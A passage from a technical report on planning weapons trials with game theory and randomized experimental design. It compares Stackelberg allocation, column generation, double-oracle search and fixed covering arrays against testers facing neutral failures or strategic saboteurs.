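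The tester in this game can also plan the whole sequence of trials in advance, because until the game ends, each trial shows only that it found nothing. Adapting the plan is worthwhile when trials reveal more. If a weapon recognizes trucks at 900 meters in clear air but at only 400 meters in light fog, the tester should try dense fog next, even though the weapon has not yet failed. A saboteur who knows that the tester follows such trends will prefer a flaw that gives no warning, such as a single marking that the weapon misreads.

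### One trial, several weaknesses

The model so far has given each scenario its own weakness, but a trial in one scenario can reveal different weaknesses. A night trial in fog with decoys, for example, can reveal a problem with fog, a problem with decoys, or one that appears only in fog and darkness together. The follower therefore now picks a weakness j instead of a scenario, and a matrix replaces the single detection probability. Its entry pᵢⱼ is the chance that one trial in scenario i reveals weakness j. If trials detect or miss a weakness independently of one another, the chance that a list of trials misses weakness j is the product of (1 − pᵢⱼ) over the trials in the list.

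A weakness is much easier for the tester to find when it depends on only a few conditions. In the six-factor example from the start of the report, the tester draws 40 trials at random from 4,096 scenarios. A weakness confined to one scenario then has about a 1 percent chance of being found. One that needs only three particular conditions, such as fog, decoys and moonlight, appears in 64 scenarios, which raises the chance to 47 percent.

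| Conditions the weakness needs | Share of scenarios containing them | Chance of discovery, trials never miss | Chance of discovery, trials miss half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | over 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 92% | 72% |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 47% | 27% |
| 4 | 1 in 256 | 14% | 8% |
| 6 | 1 in 4,096 | 1% | 0.5% |

The table assumes that a trial reveals a weakness whenever the conditions that trigger it are present. But one failure can mask another. If fog alone makes the weapon lose its target, the tester cannot see whether the decoys would have fooled it. The tester may have to fix the fog problem and run the trial again.

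Overlap also means the tester can no longer solve the allocation game using only the coverage of each scenario and ignoring the lists. Suppose a weakness shows up in both A and B, a trial of either always reveals it, and each scenario has a coverage of one half. If the tester always runs exactly one of the two, discovery is certain. If the tester runs both half the time and neither the other half, the chance of discovery is one half. The coverages are the same in both cases, so the tester also has to know which scenarios appear together on a list.

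### Costs, ranges and safety rules

When trials differ in cost, a limit on spending can replace the limit on the number of trials: k₁c₁ + k₂c₂ + … ≤ B, where kᵢ is the cost of a trial in scenario i. This constraint limits only the average spending over many draws. In the five-scenario example, suppose trials never miss, a trial costs two units in scenario 1 and one unit in the others, and the budget is two units. The linear program gives coverages of 0.59, 0.49 and 0.32 for the first three scenarios and a guaranteed loss of 4.07.

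A tester cannot follow that plan without overspending in some campaigns. Scenario 1 uses the whole budget, so it can never run alongside scenario 2, and their coverages cannot add up to more than 1. The best plan that always stays within budget runs scenario 1 alone with probability 5/9 and scenarios 2 and 3 together with probability 4/9. Its guaranteed loss is 4.44, compared with 8 for the best fixed plan. An agency that can overspend on one campaign and save on the next could use the earlier plan, which appears to have a lower loss.

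Scenarios also compete for ranges. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, studied resources of several types, each able to cover only certain targets. If each resource covers one target at a time, the problem remains easy. Suppose a desert range can host scenarios 1, 2 and 3, and a coastal range only 2 and 3. The linear program might assign these probabilities:

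| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert range | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Coastal range | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No row or column adds up to more than 1. A theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann implies that any such table is a mixture of complete assignments in which no two ranges run the same scenario. Here the tester chooses among four assignments, written with the desert scenario first and the coast scenario second: 1 and 2 (probability 0.4), 1 and 3 (0.3), 2 and 3 (0.2), and 3 and 2 (0.1).

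Weather may limit coverage even if the tester spends more. Suppose scenario 1 needs fog, each day has a 20 percent chance of fog independently of the day before, and the range is free for five days. The chance of at least one foggy day is 67 percent, so the tester can't cover the scenario with the 69 percent probability that the original plan required. The guaranteed loss rises slightly, from 3.12 to 3.28, but a tester who replaces every canceled fog trial with one in clear weather and still reports the planned coverage will underestimate the loss.

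Range safety officers may approve some combinations of trials and reject others. The tester can then assign probability only to approved lists. If the officers do not allow scenarios 1 and 3 in the same campaign, their coverages cannot add up to more than 1, and the guaranteed loss in the original example rises to 3.75. If the tester can never run scenario 1, the follower can rely on a weakness there without risk, and the loss is 10 however the tester allocates the other trials. A simulation or a component test might still reveal the weakness, and the tester could include either in the plan as another kind of trial with its own cost and detection probability.

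### Why exact solutions become hard

Restrictions on ranges and overlap between trials can together make the linear program overstate coverage. A counterexample in the 2010 paper by Korzhyk and colleagues can be adapted to testing. One range can run scenarios 1 and 2 together or 3 and 4 together. Another can run 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. If each range chooses between its two options with equal probability, it covers each scenario half the time, and adding the two ranges gives every scenario an apparent coverage of 1. But the two ranges always run one scenario in common, so they cover only three of the four, and the true average coverage is 0.75.

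The paper establishes exactly when this kind of difficulty makes the problem NP-hard.

| Scenarios one resource can cover together | Identical resources | Resources of different types |
|---|---|---|
| One | easy | easy |
| Two, always one from each of two groups | easy | hard |
| Any two | easy | hard |
| Three or more | hard | hard |

The hard cases remain hard in zero-sum games. The proof for the bottom row uses a known puzzle. Suppose there are 30 weaknesses and the tester can choose ten trials, each certain to reveal a particular three. The tester can bring the loss to zero only if some ten trials reveal all 30 weaknesses without repeating any. A method that always found the best plan would therefore determine whether ten such trials exist, which is NP-hard in general.

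Weapon trials belong in the bottom row. In the six-factor example, every trial contains 20 combinations of three conditions. The result concerns the worst case, though, so a tester may still be able to solve ordinary problems or find a plan close to the best.

### Adding one list at a time

*Column generation* is a way to work with whole lists without writing them all out. Each list's probability is an unknown in a linear program, and the method is named for the column of numbers that each unknown has. The tester starts with a few lists and finds the best probabilities for them. The same calculation gives the follower's best mix of weaknesses against those lists. The tester then looks for a new list that would do better against that mix, adds it and solves the program again.

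The original example, with two trials that never miss, takes four rounds.

| Round | Guaranteed loss | Follower relies on | Pair added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: only the pair 1 and 2 | 6 | scenario 3 | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | 4 | scenario 4 | 2 and 4 |
| 3 | 3.43 | scenario 2 (0.43) or 3 (0.57) | 2 and 3 |
| 4 | 3.12 | scenarios 1 to 4 | none |

In the third round, a trial in either scenario 2 or scenario 3 would reduce the expected loss by 3.43, and no other trial would reduce it, so the best pair to add is 2 and 3. In the first two rounds, several pairs were equally good, so the choice among them was arbitrary. In the fourth round, the follower's mix is the one from the minimax example, and no pair of trials brings the loss below 3.12 against it. This proves that the plan is the best possible, even though the tester has written down only four of the ten pairs.

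The saving is far greater in large problems, because an optimal plan never needs more lists than there are weaknesses. Costs and safety rules are easy to include, since the tester ignores any list that is too expensive or lacks approval. A tester who runs out of computing time can stop early and use the latest plan, and its guaranteed loss is valid as long as the program includes every weakness.

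Finding the next list is the hard part. Korzhyk and colleagues used the dual of this method, in which each list is a constraint instead of an unknown. They showed that a fast algorithm for pairing objects always finds the next list if the resources are identical and each covers at most two targets. For trials that reveal three or more weaknesses, the search can be NP-hard, and the tester may have to accept a good list instead of the best one.

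### Using a simulator to find the follower's reply

Column generation requires a complete list of weaknesses, which a tester of an autonomous weapon does not have. The *double-oracle method* builds up both sides of the game. An oracle, in this sense, is any procedure that finds a best response. Applied to test planning, the method would work as follows:

1. The tester starts with a few lists of trials and a few known or suspected weaknesses, and estimates the loss for every combination of list and weakness.
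2. A solver finds the best probabilities for both sides in this small game.
3. The tester's oracle looks for the list of trials that does best against the follower's current mix of weaknesses.
4. The follower's oracle runs the weapon's software in a simulator, varying the conditions and looking for failures. It scores each failure by its severity multiplied by the chance that the current plan would miss it.
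5. The tester adds the new list and the new weakness to the game and returns to step 2. The process stops when neither oracle finds an improvement.

An ordinary search for failures tends to return the most severe ones or the easiest to find. The score in step 4 directs the search toward failures that are both severe and unlikely to come up in the planned trials. The tester doesn't need to start with a list of weaknesses, and each round shows where the current plan is weakest.

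If the game is finite and both oracles always find a true best response, the method ends with an equilibrium. A simulator search does not guarantee a true best response. If it finds no worse failure, there may be none, or the search may have been too short, and the result does not show which. It also cannot find a failure that the simulator does not reproduce. The reported loss is therefore guaranteed only against the weaknesses found so far, and the true loss may be higher.

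Clarkson and Lin's algorithm for the related search game has a firmer guarantee. It solves a series of finite games in which the searcher has only a limited set of sequences, and computes upper and lower bounds on the full game's value each time. Their proof that the bounds converge relies on the rule about where to look next, which gives an exact best response to any hiding strategy. Nobody has such a rule for finding failures in a weapon's software.

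### Losses that the tester has to measure

The estimates in step 1 may take the most work. With 100 lists and 100 weaknesses there are 10,000 combinations, and each may need many simulator runs. A tester should measure some losses more carefully than others, because some errors matter more. In the five-scenario example, the loss in scenario 5 could be anything up to 3.12 without changing the plan. But if the loss in scenario 4 is really 5 and not 4, a follower who knows this can raise the tester's expected loss from 3.12 to 3.90.

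*Optimal Offline Experimentation for Games* uses the design of experiments to measure such payoffs. Its example is a simulated computer-security contest in which the attacking team has six possible policies and the defending team eight, making 48 combinations. The researchers chose 24 of them to keep the average prediction error low and ran each ten times. They then fitted a regression model to the scores and used it to predict the other 24. The predictions gave one equilibrium, in which the attackers persist and never exploit the firewall as a base, while the defenders start at the firewall, inspect it and move on quickly if they find no patch. The researchers estimated a 95 percent probability that this was a true equilibrium of the simulated game and ran no more combinations.

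That probability relies on the regression model, whose only interactions are between one attacking choice and one defending choice. The probability would be too high if the outcome depended on a combination of three or four choices, as failures of machine-learning components may. The study does show that a fixed design and a game can be used together. A tester could use a fixed design to estimate the losses and then randomize the trials based on those estimates.

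Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik apply a similar idea to the double-oracle method in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (September 2026). They use policy-space response oracles, a version of the method in which each new strategy is usually a neural network trained as a best response. The table of payoffs grows every round, and filling it in takes most of the computation, so they measure only a few payoffs and predict the rest with a model trained on all earlier measurements. To choose what to measure next, they multiply the model's uncertainty about a payoff by an estimate of how much the equilibrium depends on it. They also measure some payoffs at random, because the model's predictions can be wrong even where its estimated uncertainty is low.

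The method relies on the fact that, to check that neither player would gain by switching strategies, it is enough to know how each player's options perform against the strategies the other actually uses. If the defender has n strategies and uses s of them, and the attacker has m and uses r, this check takes nr + ms − sr of the nm payoffs. With 21 strategies on each side and two in use on each, that is 80 of the 441 payoffs. With 12 in use on each side, it is 360, which is most of them. Good randomized test plans may use many lists, so a tester would need to check how many are in use before expecting to need far fewer payoffs.

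Lanier and colleagues compared the methods on artificial games with known payoffs, adding noise to each measurement. They ran 12 rounds with 16 random seeds, and each budgeted method could use 256 simulator runs. They judged the results by *exploitability*, the most that either player could gain by switching strategies, as a fraction of the range of payoffs. The second game in the table is Colonel Blotto, in which two commanders divide their soldiers among several battlefields.

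| Method | Simulator runs | Exploitability, game with informative strategy descriptions | Exploitability, Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanier and colleagues' method | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Best competing method with the same budget | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Payoffs measured at random | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Every payoff measured | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

In the first game, the method did about as well as measuring everything, with a third as many measurements. Its apparent lead was not statistically significant. In Colonel Blotto, where the equilibrium uses more strategies, measuring everything was clearly better. About 62 percent of the method's gain over random measurement came from predicting the missing payoffs and 38 percent from choosing what to measure. The method also needed the fewest measurements on two simulators of network defense.

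These results come from computed models, and none of the games involves a weapon or a test plan. The results also concern Nash equilibria. In a game that is not zero-sum, a tester who commits first needs to know how the follower would respond to other commitments the tester could have made. Payoffs that are irrelevant to a Nash equilibrium may therefore matter to a Stackelberg plan.

The method's other demanding step is finding the best responses. *UC-PSRO* (Jiang, August 2026) used policy-space response oracles to train a simulated swarm of 25 drones. The drones had to reach an objective defended by three fixed air-defense sites and three interceptors, while two jammers disrupted their communications. A public United States Air Force request for proposals inspired the study, but the study's ranges, speeds and kill probabilities are all synthetic.

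Drones trained with the full method for eight rounds had a success rate between 0 and 1 percent, compared with 23 to 35 percent for drones trained against a fixed scripted enemy. Adding simulated communication failures to the scripted training raised the rate to between 35 and 62 percent. A simple hand-written controller that always steered toward the objective succeeded every time. The game may not have caused the poor results, because the full method also trained the drones to follow changing priorities, and drones trained with that feature alone did almost as badly. Jiang did not test the game-based training by itself.

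The comparison of exploitability is more relevant to test planning. Jiang trained a new enemy against each finished swarm and found no reliable difference between the swarm from the full method and the one trained against a script. An earlier version had shown a tenfold advantage for the full method, but both swarms had been avoiding the objective, and the advantage disappeared when Jiang corrected the rewards. The corrected result is also uncertain, since the new enemies had little training and may have missed weaknesses that better-trained ones would find. A test agency using a simulator to play the follower would face the same doubt whenever its search found no weaknesses. Jiang treated the contest as zero-sum so that a linear program could solve each round exactly, and left a Stackelberg version to future work.

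## Randomized and fixed designs compared

When a failure is neutral, nobody is trying to predict which scenarios the tester will choose, so unpredictability has no obvious benefit. Choosing scenarios at random also gives up some of the advantages of a well-chosen list.

### What a fixed design measures

DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013) is a collection of training material from the Pentagon's operational test office. One of its examples compares a new air-to-ground missile with an older one. There are four factors with two levels each: the type of missile, the range to the target, the altitude and the airspeed. Testers run each of the 16 combinations once and record how far the missile lands from its target. Averaging the results by range and airspeed gives this table, in which each figure covers four trials (the example gives no units):

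| | Lower airspeed | Higher airspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Short range | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| Long range | 9.9 | 40.8 |

The missiles miss badly only when long range and high airspeed occur together. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Its p-value is 0.0043, so if the two factors did not interact, chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about four times in a thousand. A tester who started at short range and low airspeed and changed one factor at a time would have seen no harm from either change. In the same 16 trials, the average miss is 17.1 for the new type of missile and 18.5 for the old one, a difference that chance easily explains.

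The tester can also calculate in advance a fixed design's *power*, the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. For a 32-run test of a shipboard computer network, DOT&E calculated a power of 93 percent for the effect of heavy network traffic if the effect was as large as the random scatter between runs, and 54 percent if it was half as large. Under a randomized plan, power varies from draw to draw. One draw might put all the fog trials at night, and the tester could not then separate the effect of fog from that of darkness.

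Changing the mix of scenarios can also mislead people who look only at averages. In DOT&E's account of mine-detection tests on Virginia-class submarines, performance seemed to have fallen since an earlier round of testing, but the second minefield contained a different mix of mines. When analysts separated the results by type of mine, they found no significant change in the performance of the upgraded sonar array. A randomized plan would change the mix of scenarios in every campaign, so testers would have to compare results scenario by scenario or with a statistical model.

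These strengths depend on a fairly regular response, which autonomous weapons may not have. *How Much Testing is Enough?* (Wojton, Avery and Simpson, 2019) reviews 25 years of American defense testing and judges that progress on this question has been substantial in the use of statistics but minimal for artificial intelligence and autonomous systems.

### The price of insurance

The five-scenario example shows how much randomizing raises the expected loss when the failure is neutral. The losses are again 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, the tester can run two trials, and a trial always finds a weakness in the scenario it tests. If the weakness is equally likely to be in any of the five scenarios, running scenarios 1 and 2 gives an expected loss of (6 + 4 + 2)/5 = 2.40. No other plan does better, because those two trials remove the largest losses.

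| Plan | Expected loss, neutral failure | Expected loss, strategic follower |
|---|---|---|
| Run scenarios 1 and 2 | 2.40 | 6 |
| Run scenario 1, then draw scenario 2 (probability 2/3) or 3 (1/3) | 2.53 | 4 |
| Stackelberg plan | 2.89 | 3.12 |
| Two scenarios uniformly at random | 3.60 | 6 |

The Stackelberg plan's loss is 0.49 higher than the fixed list's if the failure is neutral and 2.88 lower if a follower knows the coverages but not the draw. The choice between them therefore depends on how likely a strategic follower is. If they were the only choices, the Stackelberg plan would be better once that chance exceeded about 15 percent. Choosing uniformly at random is the worst plan in the table for a neutral failure and gives no more protection than the fixed list.

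The plan in the second row is often the best compromise. It always runs the most important scenario and chooses only the other trial at random. For an extra loss of 0.13, it provides about 70 percent of the Stackelberg plan's protection. It has the lowest expected loss of any possible plan if the chance of a strategic follower is between about 6 and 21 percent. The fixed list is best below that range, and the full Stackelberg plan is best only above about 33 percent.

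Good records of past failures increase the extra expected loss from using the Stackelberg plan instead of a fixed list. Suppose they show that half of all weaknesses occur in scenario 4 and the rest are spread evenly over the other four scenarios. The best fixed list is then scenarios 1 and 4, with an expected loss of 2.00, compared with 2.98 for the Stackelberg plan. The new list is also more exposed to an opponent, who can cause a loss of 8 by relying on scenario 2.

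### When Nature is the opponent

Statisticians have studied a similar game in which the opponent is "Nature", the unknown state of the world, rather than a hostile player. The tester wants a plan that performs acceptably whatever that state is. Waite and Woods (2020) showed in *Minimax efficient random experimental design strategies* that choosing a design at random can lower the worst expected loss in this game.

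The smallest example has three trials and one factor, such as altitude, with a low, a middle and a high level. The tester fits a straight line to the results, and somebody later uses the line to predict performance at one of the three levels. The tester does not know in advance which level that will be. The loss is the variance of the prediction divided by the variance of a single trial.

The best fixed design puts one trial at each altitude, and its worst variance is 0.83, at either end. If the tester puts two trials at one end and one at the other, the variance is 0.5 at the end with two and 1 at the end with one. If the tester tosses a coin to decide which end gets two, the variance averages 0.75 at both ends and less in the middle. Randomizing improves on the best fixed design because the altitude that matters does not depend on the toss.

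The gain is larger with six trials, two factors and a curved response. The worst variance is 2.75 for the best fixed design and 1.55 for the best randomized plan, which draws from eight designs. A tester who will draw only once may worry about getting a bad design. Waite and Woods calculated that, at the point that matters, the variance has at least a 68 percent chance of being below 2.75 and at most a 12 percent chance of being above it.

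As in the allocation game, randomizing stops helping if the opponent sees the draw. If the person who needs the prediction could choose the altitude after seeing the design, the worst variance in the three-trial example would be 1 with the coin flip and 0.83 with the fixed design. Waite and Woods consider such a hostile Nature implausible, which is reasonable for a sensor's behavior in fog.

Waite and Woods consider the case where the model is wrong and the true response is the fitted curve plus an unknown error. They limit the error's total squared size over the whole range of conditions but not its height at any one point, which statisticians call an L2 class of errors. They also take the fitted curve to be the best of its type, so changing its coefficients would not reduce the error. The class includes errors that are enormous at the points of a fixed design and close to zero everywhere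 else. A tester using that design would see only the enormous values, and the predictions could be wrong by any amount. The expected loss of any fixed design with a finite number of trials is therefore unbounded.

One way to protect against errors in the model is to shift the whole design by a random amount. If a plan calls for trials at ranges of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 meters, the tester might draw a number between −50 and 50 and add it to all three. The spacing between trials stays the same, but narrow spikes in the model's error are unlikely to fall on the chosen points, so the expected loss has a limit. In an example with 12 trials, three factors and a small amount of model error, the limit is 7.03 times the variance of a single trial. The loss of the standard fixed design is 3.92 if the model is exactly right, but has no limit if the model is wrong. When the model is right, the shifted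 design is typically about 70 percent as efficient as the fixed one.

*Jittering and Clustering* (Wiens, 2024) assumes the same class of errors but moves the trials separately. In *jittering*, the tester divides the trials among small intervals around well-chosen points and randomly draws the exact conditions within each interval. In simulations with ten trials and a straight-line model, losses were lower and steadier when each interval received exactly one trial than when the number per interval was also random. *Clustering* starts from a standard design that repeats trials at a few points and spreads the repeats around those points.

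| Fitted model | Increase in variance from clustering | Worst squared bias, almost no spreading | Worst squared bias, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10% | 319 | 2.67 |
| Quadratic | 9% | 213 | 2.62 |
| Cubic | 8% | 193 | 2.54 |

This protection, too, holds only before the tester draws the points. Wiens notes that after the draw the worst-case loss becomes unbounded again, because some error in the class would fit those points exactly.

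Reducing the worst loss from infinite to finite is a limited reason for a weapons tester to randomize. The loss is infinite only if a factor such as range or speed varies continuously and the error happens to fall exactly on the chosen points. In earlier work, Wiens considered protection against such an error unrealistic and recommended a fixed approximation. If the tester has a finite table of terrains, weather and countermeasures, the worst loss is finite whether the plan is randomized or fixed. An error concentrated on the test points is much more plausible if a developer has tuned the weapon to them, but the failure is then no longer neutral.

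The choice of probabilities also matters. Azriel (2021), in *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators*, limits the mean squared difference between the true response and the best-fitting polynomial, again without limiting it at any single point. The tester draws the conditions from a chosen distribution and weights each result in inverse proportion to how often the distribution selects such conditions. Without the weights, the fit would favor the conditions sampled most often. For a straight line, the best distribution samples the ends of the range four times as densely as the middle when measurements are fairly precise, and twice as densely when they are very noisy.

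Azriel tested this distribution in 100,000 simulated experiments of 50 trials each. When the true response was quadratic and the fitted model was a straight line, the average error was 2.69, compared with 3.42 for uniform sampling. When the true response was cubic and the fitted model was quadratic, the errors were 4.06 and 6.21. With six times the noise variance, the advantage over uniform sampling fell from 21 to 6 percent in the first case and from 35 to 11 percent in the second. The simulations included only random plans, so they show that some ways of randomizing are much better than others, but not that randomizing beats a fixed design.

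The case for shuffling the order of trials is stronger. DOT&E warns that testers have to allow for crews improving with practice as well as for drift in the equipment. In an example from Waite and Woods with 20 trials and three factors, the worst expected error was at least four times as high in a fixed order as in a random one. However, they also found that a poorly chosen set of trials in random order did far worse than a good set in a fixed order.

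### Whether a Bayesian should randomize

A Bayesian tester assigns a probability to each place where the weakness might be and chooses the plan with the lowest expected loss. This tester never needs to randomize, because the expected loss of a randomized plan is a weighted average of the expected losses of the lists it might produce, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest value. In the five-scenario example, the Stackelberg plan draws one of four pairs of scenarios. If the weakness is equally likely to be in any of the five scenarios, these pairs have expected losses of 2.4, 2.8, 3.2 and 3.6. The plan's expected loss is their weighted average, 2.89, so the tester would do better to run the pair with an expected loss of 2.4.

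Bayesians such as Dennis Lindley have long used this reasoning to argue that randomizing is unnecessary. Kasy (2016) applied it to experiments that assign people to treatments, in *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize, and What They Could Do Instead*. Kasy argues that instead of randomizing, the experimenter should choose the assignment that minimizes the expected error, given what the experimenter knows about the participants.

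The mathematics is correct, but it applies only if the probabilities stay the same whichever plan the tester chooses. A saboteur who can predict the tester's list will hide the flaw outside it, and will move the flaw if the tester changes the list in a way the saboteur can also predict. The Bayesian argument is therefore convincing for neutral failures but much weaker for strategic ones.

Randomizing can be the best choice for Bayesians even if all failures are neutral. Waite and Woods cite work by Berry and Kadane, and by Bonassi and colleagues, in which this is true if several parties have different prior information, or if the person who designs the study is not the one who analyzes it or makes the final decision. In weapons testing, a test agency often designs the trials while military leaders and legislators decide whether to buy the weapon, and they may not share the agency's view of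 where it is likely to fail.

*A Theory of Experimenters* (Banerjee, Chassang, Montero and Snowberg, 2020) combines both concerns in one model. The experimenter gives some weight to the result they expect and the rest to the worst result expected by any member of a skeptical audience. In this model, randomizing is best when the sample is large and the skeptics get substantial weight. An experimenter with few observations may do better with a fixed design, which matters where live trials are scarce.

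The five-scenario table can represent their model too. The harshest skeptic is sure the weakness is wherever the plan leaves the largest expected loss, and so expects the same losses as a tester facing a strategic follower. A tester who gives skeptics a weight of 10 percent should therefore always run scenario 1 and randomize the other trial. Randomizing works only if the skeptics judge the plan before the draw, because someone convinced that the weakness is in scenario 3 will not be reassured by a draw that omitted it.

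### Paying for one trial at a time

The Pentagon's operational test office has also funded a Bayesian way to allocate trials. *Adaptive Test & Evaluation via Bayesian Decision Theory* (Ferry, Crookston and Ahmed, 2024) describes Dynamo, a prototype developed at the company Metron. Dynamo is meant to compare the cost of each possible trial with the expected value of what testers would learn from it, using the same units for both.

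Their simplest example is a system that costs $400 million to build and has a 50 percent chance of being good. A good system is worth $1 billion and a bad one nothing. Building it untested has an expected value of $100 million. A $20 million test that reveals whether the system is good lets the buyer avoid building a bad one, which raises the expected value to 0.5 × $600 million − $20 million = $280 million. The test would be worthwhile at any price below $200 million.

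Real trials give partial information, so the prototype keeps a probability distribution over the system's performance and updates it after every result. Ferry and colleagues developed the prototype mainly around the Q-53, a radar that locates enemy artillery from the flight of its shells. Each trial records the range, angle, radar mode, munition type and error in the estimated firing position. Their model separates variation that would remain after any amount of testing from uncertainty that more trials would reduce.

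A trial has value in this system only if it could help change a later decision. If a weapon is almost certain to pass or fail, another trial is worth little, even if the tester knows its performance only roughly. Trials are worth most when the evidence is close to the boundary between two decisions, such as accepting the weapon and sending it back for improvement. A fixed design that aims for equal precision everywhere can waste trials on questions that no longer affect the decision.

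For the neutral failure in the five-scenario example, this method would assign the first two trials to scenarios 1 and 2, removing expected losses of 2 and 1.6. A third trial, in scenario 3, would remove 1.2, and a fourth, in scenario 4, would remove 0.8. If each trial cost 1 on the same scale, the tester should run only three. The allocation game takes the budget as given, whereas this calculation also shows how large it should be.

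The same logic makes the tester predictable, because anyone who knows the model, the costs and the results so far can work out which trial comes next. The method could in principle include an opponent who reacts to the plan, but Ferry and colleagues treat performance as something to learn about rather than something an opponent chooses.

The full version is also far from routine use. Ferry and colleagues concede that test schedules seldom allow testers to choose trials as they go, that canceling planned trials saves little money, and that officials find it hard to put numbers on their priorities. Exact calculation is practical only in simple cases, because the value of the next trial depends on the value of every trial that might follow. Cost data may also be a problem, since Wojton and colleagues found that the American military services had no standard way of accounting for test costs.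 As of 2024, the first deployment had not yet happened. It was planned to start by displaying what testers know and to add the choice of trials in a later phase.

### Covering arrays and random suites

For finding failures rather than measuring effects, the natural fixed design is a *covering array*, the kind of list used in combinatorial testing. The usual alternative is a random suite, in which each trial is drawn independently from all possible scenarios. For the six-factor example, it is possible to construct a list of 64 trials in which every combination of three levels from different factors appears exactly once. The table compares that list's chance of finding a weakness with that of 64 random trials. These chances are calculated, not measured on real systems, and they assume that each combination of the given size is equally likely to be the one that triggers the weakness.

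| Conditions the weakness needs | Covering array, trials never miss | Random suite, trials never miss | Covering array, trials miss half the time | Random suite, trials miss half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98% | 94% | 87% |
| 3 | 100% | 63% | 50% | 40% |
| 4 | 25% | 22% | 12.5% | 12% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The array has a large advantage only for weaknesses that need exactly three conditions. Random trials find nearly all the weaknesses that need two, and neither method finds many that need four or more. Random suites repeat some combinations and omit others, but this matters less when the suite is large compared with the number of combinations. The array is therefore the better choice for a tester who expects failures to depend on two or three listed factors. Its advantage disappears if failures depend on something outside the table, such as the exact position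 of a shadow, unless the trials also vary that condition.

The array omits 2,880 of the 3,840 combinations of four conditions, and an opponent who knows the array can again hide a flaw in one of the omitted combinations. The tests would not find that flaw, although the table gives the array a 25 percent chance of discovery.

### Randomizing within a fixed design

The tester can remove that certainty without giving up the array. Each factor's four labels are interchangeable, so the tester can assign them to conditions, such as fog and snow, at random and separately for each factor. Every combination of three conditions still appears exactly once, so the tests will catch any weakness that needs only three if trials never miss. For a saboteur who knows the method but not the assignment, every combination of four now has a 25 percent chance of appearing. Against this saboteur, the relabeled array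 does at least as well as the random suite for every number of conditions in the table.

This hybrid treats all combinations as equally important and equally easy to run. If desert and snow cannot occur together, or if one combination would cause far more damage than the rest, the tester must alter the array or add trials chosen by the linear program. A tester with 80 trials might use 64 for the relabeled array and draw the other 16 from the most dangerous scenarios.

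Another common hybrid is to draw a list at random, check whether it is balanced, and draw again if it isn't. Banerjee and colleagues found that a moderate number of redraws improves balance and reduces protection only slowly in the experiments they studied. But redrawing also changes the coverages, and a tester who ignores this will overstate the protection. Suppose a tester using the five-scenario Stackelberg plan redraws whenever the list omits scenario 1. Scenario 1 is then always on the list, but the coverage of scenario 2 falls from 0.61 to 0.43 and that of scenario 4 from 0.22 to zero. The guaranteed loss rises from 3.12 to 4.53. The plan that always runs scenario 1 and then draws scenario 2 or 3 with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 has a guaranteed loss of only 4, because its probabilities were chosen with scenario 1 already on the list.

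## Computed models in which a developer or test-taker prepares

A developer who knows which tests are coming can prepare for those and neglect everything else. Two published models, one of software testing and one of exams, treat this as a Stackelberg game with a limited number of tests. They calculate what a rational developer or examinee would do, and neither concerns weapons.

### Regression tests that developers can predict

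Software teams keep collections of *regression tests*, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. The collections grow until testers can run only a selection. Kukreja, Halfond and Tambe (2013), in *Randomizing regression tests using game theory*, address the concern that developers often know the selection and may submit poorly checked code for the parts of the software it doesn't cover. In their game, the tester is the leader and the developers are followers. Limits such as the number of testers determine how many tests can run. Solving the game gives the scheduling probabilities that maximize the tester's expected payoff.

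An example with invented numbers shows how such a plan could change a developer's behavior. Suppose a program has 50 modules and the testers can check ten each night. A developer who skips the usual checks on a module saves one hour, but loses four hours if a regression test exposes the neglect. If the testers always check the same ten modules, the developer can safely neglect the other 40. If they draw ten at random, each module has a coverage of 0.2, and the developer's expected gain from neglecting it is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. With an eleventh test each night, careful work is the better choice in every module. If the developer lost nine hours instead of four when a test exposed the neglect, a coverage of 0.1 would be enough to reduce the expected gain to zero.

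Kukreja and colleagues published their work as a six-page "new ideas" paper with an example application. The example can show that a tester could set up the game and calculate a schedule, but not that developers neglect untested code as often as the model assumes, or that a randomized schedule would catch more faults in a working software company. Software companies can also repeat regression tests every night, so developers can learn the probabilities from experience and testers get many random draws, while a weapon program may get only one.

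Some software testers randomize for a reason that does not involve an opponent. *A probabilistic alternative to regression suites*, a paper from IBM, notes that a test becomes less likely to find bugs the more often it is run, and describes generating new tests at random instead. So if a company found more bugs after randomizing its tests, that alone would not show that its developers had been gaming the old ones.

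### Exam questions that have leaked

Questions from large exams, such as driving tests and the TOEFL English test, are easy to find online. In *Game-Theoretic Question Selection for Tests*, Li and Conitzer (2017) assume the questions have leaked and rely on examinees being unable to memorize them all. Their paper extends a 2013 conference version.

The tester has a pool of questions and can ask only some of them. Each examinee's *type* consists of the questions that examinee finds hard and the number of answers they can memorize. The tester knows how common each type is but not which type will sit the exam. After the tester commits to probabilities, the examinee memorizes answers to some of the hard questions, and the tester then draws the test using those probabilities. In a *binary test*, one wrong answer means failure. In a *scored test*, the examinee loses a set number of points for each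 wrong answer.

Li and Conitzer suggest that the same model could fit nuclear inspections, in which inspectors can visit only a few suspect sites and the inspected party can hide illicit activity at only a few. In a weapons test, each question corresponds to a scenario, and memorizing an answer corresponds to preparing the weapon for that scenario. A trial helps only if it uses a scenario the developer has not prepared for, whereas in the allocation game it helps only if it takes place where the follower has put a weakness.

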